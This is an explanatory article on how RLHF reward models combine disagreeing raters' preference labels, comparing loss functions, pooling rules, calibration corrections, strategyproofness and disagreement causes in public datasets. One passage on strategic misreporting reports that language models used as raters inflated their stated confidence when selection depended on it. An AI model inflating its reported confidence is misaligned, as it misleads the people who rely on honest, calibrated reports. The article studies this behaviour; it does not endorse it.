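# How reward models combine preference labels from raters who disagree

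## What raters report and how a reward model learns from it

A reward model is a program that scores answers from an AI language model, with higher scores for answers that people prefer. To build one, developers show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters while the language model trains, which takes far more judgements than people could supply. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

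Raters often disagree about which answer is better, and they also differ in how sure they are or how much they think the difference matters. The reward model still gives each answer a single score. Training minimizes the loss, a formula that measures how badly the scores fit the raters' labels. The choice of loss determines how conflicting labels combine, including whether several raters who lean slightly one way outweigh one who leans strongly the other way.

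### From two answers to a trained model

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which two language models were asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A, in tidy rhyming couplets, is about a fish who finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. Poem B rhymes more loosely and jokes about a goldfish's three-second memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and Lambert's point is that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer.

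The next step is to collect labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs of answers. The raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

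To make the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output one number for a prompt and an answer. A language model then wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Raters took no part in this stage, so if they had disagreed about the goldfish poems, their disagreement could affect the language model only through the reward model's scores for the two poems.

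### The margin and the log loss

Call the reward model's score for answer A minus its score for answer B the margin, m. To connect the margin to what raters do, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A is the logistic function of the margin:

P(A preferred) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. If p is that chance, the margin is the log-odds of A, log(p/(1−p)). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score changes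 none of the probabilities, as Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*.

The log loss is minus the (natural) logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the rater chose A, that is

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

At a margin of 0, the model gives the label a probability of one half, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss falls to 0.313 at a margin of 1 and to 0.049 at a margin of 3. If the rater chose B, the sign of the margin flips and the loss becomes log(1 + e^m), which grows almost linearly with m when m is large.

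A label that records only the winner is a hard label. A soft label is a probability between 0 and 1 that A is better. Both go back to the way Christiano and colleagues stored their data. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and each judgement became a pair of weights: all the weight on the better clip, or half on each if the rater found them equally good. (If the rater could not compare the clips, the pair stayed out of the data.) An even split is a soft label of 0.5, and the same formula accepts any other value p:

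loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

| Label | Loss at margin 0 | Loss at margin 1 | Loss at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label for A | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| Hard label for B | 0.693 | 1.313 | 3.049 |
| Soft label, 60% for A | 0.693 | 0.713 | 1.249 |

With a hard label for A, a larger margin always lowers the loss. With a soft label of 60% for A, the loss is lowest when the model also gives A a probability of 60%, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.41, and it rises as the margin grows beyond that. Training on a rater's report of 60% therefore raises the margin if it is below about 0.41 and lowers it if it is above.

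When five raters judge the same pair, training adds up their five losses, all at the same margin, and moves the margin towards the value where the sum is smallest. (In a real reward model the scores of different answers also depend on one another, because one network produces them all, so no single pair gets exactly the margin that would suit it best.)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, applies the same log loss to the language model itself. An answer's score is now

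β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

where π is the probability that the language model in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it, usually a copy from before this training, and β is a constant. The margin is again A's score minus B's. Lowering the loss on a label for A makes A more probable relative to B, with no reinforcement learning in between. *MixDPO* (2026) points to an assumption hidden in β. Because developers normally fix one value for the whole dataset, they treat every label as equally confident and equally consistent, whoever gave it and whatever the prompt was.

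### Confidence, strength of preference and reliability

Confidence is how sure a rater is, on one comparison, that the chosen answer is better. Strength of preference is how much better the rater finds it. Either can be high while the other is low. If two answers are identical except that one misspells a word, a rater can be certain that the correctly spelled one is better but care very little about the difference. If two answers recommend different doses of a drug, a rater may know that the wrong dose could kill someone but have only a hunch about which one is wrong.

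Reliability is how often a rater is right over many comparisons. A rater who is always certain but wrong a third of the time is confident but unreliable. Reliability is defined only when there is a right answer, so the term applies to the drug doses but not to the goldfish poems.

The Bradley–Terry model uses one number, the margin, to represent both confidence and strength. If 99 raters in 100 choose the corrected spelling, the margin that best fits their hard labels is log 99, about 4.6. If 99 in 100 choose the safe dose, the margin is also 4.6, and the language model later receives as much extra reward for the spelling as for the dose. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, model the noise in raters' judgements with a scale q that varies from prompt to prompt. The chance of preferring A is then σ((r_A − r_B)/q),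 where r_A and r_B are the true values of the two answers. Doubling both the gap in value and q leaves this probability unchanged, so votes alone cannot distinguish a large difference that raters judge noisily from a small one that they judge with little noise.

Asking raters for more than a vote should help, but the questions measure different things. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had raters use a nine-point scale to report how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The researchers then worked out, for each rater, the confidence level above which they expected that rater to agree with them 80% of the time. This checked confidence against something like reliability, with the researchers' own judgement treated as correct. Meta's raters for *Llama 2* (2023) reported strength of preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure".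 The bottom grade therefore combined raters who were sure the difference was trivial with raters who had no idea which answer was better. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries three substitutes for strength: the grade a rater states, the time the rater took, and the agreement among all the raters of a pair. Agreement is a property of the group, and raters can agree unanimously even if each has only a weak preference.

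Grades carry information about whether another rater will prefer the same response. Khorasani and colleagues examined HelpSteer3, a public dataset from Nvidia in which several raters grade each pair of responses from 1 to 3 in either direction. They set aside one rater's vote at a time and checked whether it went the same way as the others'. The vote matched 96.35% of the time when the others' average grade was 1.5 or lower, and every time when it was higher. These rates are high partly because the test covered only pairs where all the remaining raters preferred the same response, which leaves out most serious disputes. Khorasani and colleagues also warn against treating the grades as calibrated probabilities or assuming that the steps between them are equal.

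The loss leaves out most of this information. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes scales with five or eight points whose answers developers reduce to a winner and a loser. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build their models, quotes a 2022 example from Anthropic, whose researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest grade and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight".

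### Error and different values

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour A and 40% favour B. A may be better, with every rater having a 40% chance of getting it wrong. Or 60% of people may really prefer A and 40% prefer B. The log loss leads to the same margin in both cases, about 0.41. In the first case, A serves everyone better, and more labels would make that clearer. In the second, more labels only measure the split more precisely, and a model that always writes A gives 40% of people the response they like less.

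Asking the same raters again can help show whether they disagree because of random error or stable differences in values. If raters split 60–40 and all the disagreement is random error, a rater picks the same side twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it all comes from stable values, the figure is 100%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries on a five-point scale, and ten of them came back three days later to repeat 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals, and with only 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, the gap could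 be chance. Still, participants were judging answers to their own questions, and few people's values change in three days, so a good part of the inconsistency must be error of some sort. Presumably the same sort of error also causes some of the disagreement when two different people judge a pair.

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one option is far better. The predicted probability then becomes 0.9σ(m) + 0.05, which never goes below 5%. However large the margin m grows, a rater who chose the lower-scored option adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, whereas the plain log loss has no limit. This cap is sensible if dissenting raters made mistakes, but if they meant their answers, it limits how much a serious objection can add to the loss.

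Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that the field has focused almost entirely on predicting preferences about answers nobody has rated yet, and has neglected how to combine the preferences of people who differ. The standard approach attributes all variation among labels to the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model. Dai and Fleisig consider this reasonable if raters do not meaningfully disagree, but they cite evidence that raters do. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of raters left out of training 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. The small drop looks reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how far the wider public would agree with these raters, who had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

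### The five-rater panel

To compare methods, suppose five raters judge the same pair of answers, A and B. In the first version, each reports a probability. Four give A a 60% chance of being better, and the fifth gives B a 99% chance, which is a soft label of 0.01 for A. In the second version, the raters use a graded scale, and four tick "A slightly better" while one ticks "B much better". Converting either version to hard labels gives four votes for A and one for B.

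The probabilities record how confident a rater is, while the grades record how strong the preference is, so the two forms are not interchangeable. A rater who ticks "much better" may be less than 99% sure of that judgment.

When four raters slightly prefer answer A and a fifth strongly prefers B, the right choice depends on facts that the labels don't record. If the answers are about drug doses, the fifth rater may be a pharmacist who noticed a mistake that the others missed, and then B should win. But the fifth rater may also be someone who is overconfident about everything, in which case the other four raters' weaker preferences could be the better guide. If the answers are poems, no rater is mistaken. Choosing A then pleases four people a little and disappoints one a lot, and it is unclear how to weigh these against each other, or whether the fifth rater means the same thing by "much"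 better as the other four would. A developer who trains on these labels still has to pick a loss, and that loss will push the reward model to score one answer above the other.

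## How each loss settles a dispute between four unsure raters and one confident rater

In the panel's probability form, four raters report 60% for A and one reports 99% for B. If training can move this pair's margin freely, the best margin favours A under some common losses and B under others.

### Fitting one margin to five reports

With hard labels, four for A and one for B, the total log loss at a margin m is

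4 log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)

The slope of this sum is 5σ(m) − 4, which is zero when σ(m) = 4/5. The best margin is log 4, or 1.39, and A wins with a probability of 80%, its share of the votes. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) states the general rule that if a share η of the labels favours A, the best margin is log(η/(1−η)), so the majority always wins. If the raters are unanimous, there is no best margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The rule holds for a single pair on its own, but log loss can go against the majority when many pairs share one set of scores. On this panel, the best margin would be the same if the fifth rater had reported 51% for B instead of 99%.

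Soft labels keep the stated confidence. A rater who reports a probability p for A adds a loss with slope σ(m) − p, so the five slopes cancel when σ(m) equals the mean report:

(4 × 0.60 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.482

Under log loss, B wins narrowly, at a margin of −0.07. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that log loss is linear in the label, so only the average label matters. Five raters who all reported 48.2% would train the reward model exactly as this divided panel does. Squared error on the probabilities, (σ(m) − p)², also gives 0.482, because the mean of a set of numbers minimizes the total squared distance to them.

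The answer changes if the developer first converts the reports to log-odds and then applies squared error to the margin itself. A report of 60% becomes 0.405 and a report of 1% becomes −4.595, so the mean is

(4 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 5 = −0.59

This corresponds to a 35.6% probability for A, so B clearly wins. Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale. Going from 90% to 99% sure adds as much to the log-odds as going from 50% to 92%, so the fifth rater's near-certainty counts for far more.

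People who combine forecasts call the mean of probabilities the linear pool and the mean of log-odds the logarithmic pool. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the linear pool combines reports of 0.1% and 50% into about 25%, while the logarithmic pool gives about 3%. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic pool has typically done better on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to very low probabilities. This is some evidence for averaging log-odds when a question has a right answer, as with the drug doses, but it has little bearing on the poems.

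Confusingly, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* associates log loss with the logarithmic pool, although log loss on the panel's soft labels gives the linear one. The two results come from measuring the same gap in opposite directions. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, depends on which distribution comes first. Training on soft labels minimizes the divergence from each report p to the model's probability q, and the best q is the mean of the reports. In the other direction, the divergence is

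q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and its slope in q is the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of p. Summed over the raters, that slope is zero at the mean of the log-odds.

Minimizing absolute error, |m − log-odds of the report|, sets the margin m to the median of the raters' log-odds. Raising the margin slightly reduces the error for each rater above it and increases the error for each rater below it by the same amount, so the total error is smallest when equal numbers of raters fall on each side. The panel's median is 0.405, or 60%, so A wins. The median would stay the same if the fifth rater's report rose from 99% to 99.9999%.

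The last rule treats the five reports as separate pieces of evidence and adds their log-odds, which is the same as multiplying their odds. Each 60% report multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, and the fifth report divides them by 99. The odds on A are then 5.06/99, or roughly 1 to 20, which gives B a probability of 95.1%. No sum of per-rater losses can produce this if each rater's loss is lowest at that rater's own report. If all five raters reported 60%, any such sum would be lowest at 60%, but adding their log-odds gives 88%. A developer who wants to add evidence this way has to combine the reports first and then train on the result as a single soft label.

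| Rule | What it computes | Probability of A | Margin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, hard labels | Share of votes | 80.0% | 1.39 | A |
| Absolute error | Median | 60.0% | 0.41 | A |
| Log loss, soft labels | Mean probability | 48.2% | −0.07 | B |
| Squared error on probabilities | Mean probability | 48.2% | −0.07 | B |
| Squared error on log-odds | Mean log-odds | 35.6% | −0.59 | B |
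| Adding log-odds | Sum of evidence | 4.9% | −2.97 | B |

Rules that agree on the winner can still differ widely in how strongly they favor it. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) illustrate this in *Every pooling rule has its world* with two reports of 0.3 and 0.8, which the formulas they consider combine into values from 0.55 to 0.86. A test that only counts correct winners doesn't measure this difference. In RLHF the difference matters later, when the language model trains on the scores, because a margin of −0.07 barely pushes the model toward B while a margin of −2.97 pushes it strongly.

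### Adding the pulls at zero

If the losses are convex, a quicker way to find the winner is to add up the raters' pulls at zero. A rater's pull at zero is minus the slope of that rater's loss at m = 0, so it is positive if the loss pushes the margin towards A and negative if it pushes towards B. A wins if the sum is positive, and B wins if it is negative.

For convex losses, the test works because the total loss is also convex, so it never dips below its tangent. If the pulls add up to more than zero, the total loss slopes downwards at m = 0, and the tangent there is higher at every negative margin than at zero. The loss is therefore higher at every negative margin than at zero. A small positive margin lowers the loss, so the minimum must be at a positive margin (or, for unanimous hard labels, infinitely far to the right). The same argument with the signs reversed covers B, and if the pulls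 cancel exactly, zero is a best margin and the pair is tied. Squared error on probabilities isn't convex in m, since the curve flattens out at both ends, but its total slope changes sign only once, so the test works there too.

The table below applies the test to the panel. Squared error includes a factor of one half so that its pull equals the log-odds. The last column gives the confidence in B at which the fifth rater would balance the other four.

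| Loss | Pull of each 60% rater | Pull of the 99% rater | Sum | Balance point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, hard labels | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | None |
| Absolute error on log-odds | +1 | −1 | +3 | None |
| Hinge loss, hard labels | +1 | −1 | +3 | None |
| Log loss, soft labels | +0.1 | −0.49 | −0.09 | 90% |
| Squared error on log-odds | +0.405 | −4.595 | −2.97 | 83.5% |

With log loss on soft labels, the confident rater has 4.9 times as much influence as an unsure one. With squared error on log-odds, the ratio is 11.3. Log loss limits each rater's influence because a soft label can be at most 0.5 away from an even split. If the four unsure raters had reported 63% instead of 60%, they would have outweighed the fifth even if the fifth had been completely certain. Log-odds have no limit, so one sufficiently confident rater can outweigh any number of others.

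Hinge loss, in the table's third row, penalizes a margin only until it reaches a target C. For a vote for A, the loss is max(0, C − m), which falls at a constant rate of 1 until it reaches zero and then stays there. Giving surer raters a larger target, say 0.405 for each of the four and 4.595 for the fifth, widens the range of margins that their loss penalizes but doesn't make the loss steeper. Each rater's loss still has a slope of 1 or −1 at m = 0. With these targets, the total loss is lowest at m = 0.405, which is also the median, so A wins.

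To give confidence more pull, the label has to multiply the loss. Liu and colleagues do this with

p max(0, C − m) + (1 − p) max(0, C + m)

which pulls with a force of 2p − 1. The panel's pulls are now +0.2 four times and −0.98 once, and B wins. The size of the win is odd, though. Between −C and C the total loss is a straight line, so the best margin lies at one end even if the line is nearly flat. Liu and colleagues set C to 2, which would give the panel a margin of −2, where log loss on the same labels gives −0.07. They compared the two losses on a small Llama model, using labels that a larger reward model had generated in place of people. With the larger model's full probabilities as labels, log loss led to 81.9% accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, against 78.0% for hinge loss. They suspect that a finer search for C would have narrowed the gap.

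### From the median to the mean with one setting

The Huber loss combines squared and absolute error. Statisticians use it to stop a few outliers from dominating an estimate. If e is the distance between the margin and a rater's log-odds, the loss is e²/2 when e is at most a threshold δ, and δe − δ²/2 when e is larger. When the margin is zero, a rater's pull is therefore the size of the rater's log-odds, capped at δ.

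When δ is very small, the cap limits all five raters to the same pull, so A wins by four to one. Once δ exceeds 0.405, the four unsure raters pull with their full log-odds, which add up to 1.62, while the confident rater still pulls with δ. So A wins if δ is below 1.62, and B wins if it is above.

The best margin itself follows from balancing the slopes. Each of the four pulls upwards with 0.405 − m and the fifth pulls downwards with δ, which gives

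m = 0.405 − δ/4

The margin is 0.41 when δ is close to zero. It falls to 0.16 at δ = 1, crosses zero at δ = 1.62, and reaches −0.34 at δ = 3. At about δ = 4, the fifth rater is also within the threshold, and for larger δ the margin stays at the mean, −0.59.

For this panel, setting the Huber threshold δ to 1.5 rather than 1.75 changes which answer wins, but nothing about the answers gives a developer a reason to prefer either value. The usual reason for using the Huber loss is to protect against wild measurements. That doesn't help much here, because the panel disagrees about whether the fifth rater is a wild measurement or the only one who noticed the problem. Setting δ at 1.62 amounts to treating any confidence above 83.5% as if it were 83.5%, at least when the margin is near zero.

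### When 99% means 80%

So far we have taken the five raters' numbers at face value. A rater is calibrated if the answers they call 99% likely to be better turn out better 99% of the time. Calibration, like reliability, requires a right answer, so we assume here that the panel is judging the drug doses.

Suppose the fifth rater's 99% judgements have been right only 80% of the time. Correcting for this raises their probability for A from 0.01 to 0.20, and the mean probability becomes 2.60/5, or 52%. Their log-odds become −1.39, which no longer outweigh the other four raters' combined 1.62, and the mean log-odds become +0.05. A now wins under both means. It also wins if the developer adds the log-odds instead of averaging them, which gives A a probability of 56%.

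The balance points in the table show how accurate the fifth rater has to be for B to win. If such judgements are right more than 90% of the time, B wins under both means. If they are right less than 83.5% of the time, A wins under both. In between, the two means disagree. At 85%, for example, the mean probability is 51% in favour of A, but the mean log-odds favour B.

If the other four raters are miscalibrated too, correcting only the confident rater could bias the result against either A or B. Suppose the fifth rater really is right 99% of the time, but the other four are underconfident and their 60% judgements are right 70% of the time. Correcting those four judgements raises the mean probability for A to 56%, so A wins, but the mean of the log-odds still favours B.

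Tammet and colleagues treat overconfidence as a factor k by which a rater exaggerates the log-odds, and correct for it by weighting that rater by 1/k. For the fifth rater, k is 4.595/1.386, or about 3.3. The correction can change the winner only if some raters exaggerate more than others, since a factor shared by all five only shrinks the margin.

k is hard to estimate for confident judgements, where it matters most. A rater who makes no mistakes in 100 confident judgements could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 97% to 99.9%. That range changes the panel's mean probability by less than one percentage point, but in log-odds it runs from 3.5 to 6.9, so the developer has to guess the largest number in the sum. Later methods estimate raters' accuracy from their disagreements as well as from checked answers.

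### Who gains by exaggerating

A rater who knows the rule may misreport their opinion. Suppose each rater wants the final probability to be as close as possible to their own. Under the mean of probabilities, one of the four unsure raters can report 100% instead of 60%. This raises the mean from 48.2% to 56.2%, closer to the 60% the rater believes, and A wins. Any report above 69% would also make A win.

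The mean of log-odds requires a bigger lie, a report above 96.7%, but it doesn't limit how far a lie can move the result. A report of 99.55% would bring the combined result to exactly 60%. The fifth rater can exaggerate too. Reporting 99.99% instead of 99% while the others stay honest raises the combined probability of B from 64% to 82%. If both sides keep exaggerating, the result soon depends on which side is willing to report the most extreme probability.

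The fifth rater cannot move the median by exaggerating, because their honest report is already below it and a more extreme one would be too. They can shift the median only by reporting something above it, which can only raise it, away from what they believe. A rule is called strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

In *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculate how much squared error this protection can add. On the panel, the median's total squared error is 1.25 times the mean's. For fitting a single number, this ratio is at most 2. For a linear model with d coefficients, they construct a weighted form of absolute error that no group of participants can gain by manipulating. Its ratio is at most d + 1, and they prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower one. For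 a reward model whose last layer has thousands of coefficients, that bound guarantees almost nothing. They also assume that each participant submits one report and cares about one prediction, whereas a rater labels many pairs and may care about all of the model's behaviour.

There is some evidence that people exploit such rules. Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof alternative. They also cite Zara, where store managers often inflated their requests for popular items in short supply because the company's forecasts used those requests. Language models, which developers also use as raters, can do the same. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fixed each model's answer and evidence, then asked it to restate its confidence under different payoffs. When selection depended on stated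 confidence, the models raised it by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral request. A penalty for inaccurate probabilities reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of the eligible models still inflated their reports enough to get selected.

Some ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage raters to exaggerate. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a rater gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A rater who is 60% sure can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting 60% and 0.6 by reporting 80%. Reducing each rater's weight in proportion to their squared error removes this incentive, but only where the developer can later check who was right. Hao and Duan also criticize the median for ignoring accuracy, which means that even a rater who has always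 been right never gets full credit.

Raters can exaggerate their preferences even through hard labels, which record a vote but not its strength, depending on how the developer uses the votes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward function to each rater's votes. One such method then adds the functions up. Suppose one rater cares only about a first feature of the answers and another only about a second. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both raters vote honestly, a is worth 1 in total and b is worth 0.75, so a wins. But the first rater can consistently vote as if they hated the second feature, which makes their fitted reward function overstate how much they prefer b. The total for a then drops to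 0.5 and b wins, so the first rater gains a quarter of a unit and the second rater gets nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total satisfaction. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A single pair of answers is easier to handle because a majority vote between two options is strategyproof. To get around the limit, they restrict the set of possible behaviours and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method takes the median of the raters' fitted weights for each feature and judges each policy by the worst case that the uncertainty in those weights allows. The gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per rater, so the protection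 is weak when each rater labels only a few pairs.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable result for ordinary RLHF, which pools all the votes without fitting a reward function to any individual. Pooled log loss is strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the model later receives the same mix of requests as in training. Real raters are less consistent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an earlier result that raters could gain by misreporting because their preferences depended on context that the reward model couldn't see. It also notes that raters become strategic once they understand the rule, so keeping the loss secret gives a developer some protection, but it means asking people to contribute to a decision without telling them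 how it works.

### What would justify each rule

Tammet and colleagues give three conditions for adding log-odds: the reports must be calibrated, the raters must have started from the same prior probability, and their evidence must be independent given the truth. A pharmacist who checks the dose and four colleagues who each consult a different reference book might come close to meeting these conditions. If the conditions hold, 95% is the right probability for B, even though four of the five raters lean the other way.

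The conditions fail easily. Suppose A came from a newer model whose answers are better 60% of the time, and all five raters know this. The four who report 60% are then only repeating what everyone already knew, and only the fifth has new evidence. Adding the five log-odds would count the shared prior five times. Subtracting the four extra copies, as the formula of Tammet and colleagues requires when extended to five reports, leaves B at 99%. Or suppose the four raters all lean towards A because it is longer. Their reports then amount to one piece of evidence, and B's probability is 98.5%. In both cases, the four reports deserve less weight than simple addition gives them, which makes B more likely. B would become less likely if the confident rater shared evidence with others or was overconfident.

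The mean of log-odds is the exact answer if every rater exaggerates by a factor equal to the number of raters, here five, or if all the raters have the same evidence. This panel can't all have the same evidence, because calibrated raters with the same evidence and the same prior would have given the same report, and these five did not.

Averaging probabilities is correct in a different situation, where only one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. For the goldfish poems, if each rater stands for a fifth of future users and each report is the chance that a user of that kind will prefer A, then 48.2% is the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers A. Liu and colleagues rely on a related assumption, that the average report is an unbiased estimate of the share of the population that prefers A. Individual raters can be far off as long as their errors cancel.

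To account for how much each rater cares, which none of these readings does, the developer has to treat the log-odds as strengths of preference. The Bradley–Terry model permits this because a rater's log-odds are the difference in value between the two answers, measured in units of that rater's own noise. On the panel, the fifth rater would then care 11 times as much as each of the others, and B would be better for the group. The main argument for adding up such values is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. As Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize it, if a group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must be maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use the same theorem to justify average utility as the target for a reward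 model.

Averaging log-odds gives every rater equal weight, a choice that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply. It measures each rater's preferences in units of that rater's own noise, which makes sense only if those units are comparable between people. If they aren't, one consistent rater who cares little can outvote several erratic raters who have more at stake.

A majority vote avoids comparing how strongly raters feel by giving each person one vote per pair. Equal votes can be fair in themselves, especially between people who disagree about values and have no common scale for measuring them. Raters also gain nothing by exaggerating on a single pair. But a large group that hardly minds either way can overrule a small group with a lot to lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that picks a rater at random and follows their choice, so a majority usually gets its way. They prove that in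 the worst case this rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare.

They then measured the loss in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The loss was limited because the extreme pattern behind the proof did not occur. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on direction and differed in strength, so ignoring strength caused little loss. In the trolley problems and the language-model answers, they also disagreed on direction. Under both the random-rater rule and the rule that maximized total welfare, some of the 2,387 people who judged the language-model answers ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

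## Why human raters disagree in two public datasets

Whether one confident rater should outweigh four hesitant raters who disagree depends on why they disagree. Most public preference data can't be used to find out why, because each pair had only one rater or the publisher kept only the majority label. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and examined the disputed pairs by hand.

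### Who judged what

MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. *ResponseRank* reports that the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes how each rater judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave an overall preference. Raters could call a pair a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. The dataset also records who gave each label and how confident they were. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters and later papers count 227, so each person judged roughly 200 pairs on average.

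In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, rather than comparing responses directly. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's scores for two responses as that rater's preference. They counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. Nvidia recruited about 1,000 US crowdworkers through the data-labelling company Scale AI, but the data don't show who gave which score. The version with all the disagreements has 11,824 pairs of responses. For its own training, Nvidia kept only the three scores that agreed most, so if four raters gave a response the lowest score and one gave it the highest, the response received the lowest score.

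Zhang and colleagues call a pair of responses diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's are diverging. They also measure agreement using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger differences between ratings more heavily. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and they find 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

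In the test samples from both datasets, raters sometimes disagreed about which response was better and sometimes only about how much better it was. Of 500 MultiPref pairs, 178 were diverging, and in 74 of those, raters on both sides called their own choice significantly better. In another 127 pairs, nobody preferred the response that the majority had rejected, so the raters differed at most over how much better the other response was or whether to call the pair a tie. Of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs, 147 were diverging, including 69 with significant preferences on both sides, and in 298 nobody opposed the majority's choice. HelpSteer2 raters therefore disagreed less often about which response was better, though this may be because they scored responses instead of comparing them.

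*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares MultiPref's crowdworkers with its experts. Only 2,885 pairs (27.6%) had both crowdworkers agreeing with each other and both experts agreeing with each other, so all four raters gave the same verdict on at most that many. Ranking the six language models behind the responses by the verdicts on those pairs still produced the same order for crowdworkers and experts. But a ranking of only six models can stay the same despite considerable disagreement about individual pairs, and a reward model trains on the individual pairs.

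Raters' stated confidence does little to resolve these disputes. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, count 41,844 confidence labels in MultiPref. Raters were "absolutely confident" in 68.9% of cases and "fairly confident" in 27.0%. They chose "not confident" or "random guess" only 1,712 times, so those answers affect at most that many pairs, while about 4,080 pairs are diverging. If the confidence labels refer to the overall preference, all four raters were at least fairly confident on more than half of the diverging pairs. Disputes like the panel's, where four raters were unsure and one was sure, are probably rare in MultiPref. Weighting votes by stated confidence changes little when there are confident raters on both sides.

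### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes of disagreement from 100 randomly chosen pairs in each dataset on which raters had diverged. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they applied the list consistently. They could assign several causes to a pair, and agreement on the complete set of causes was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

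| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
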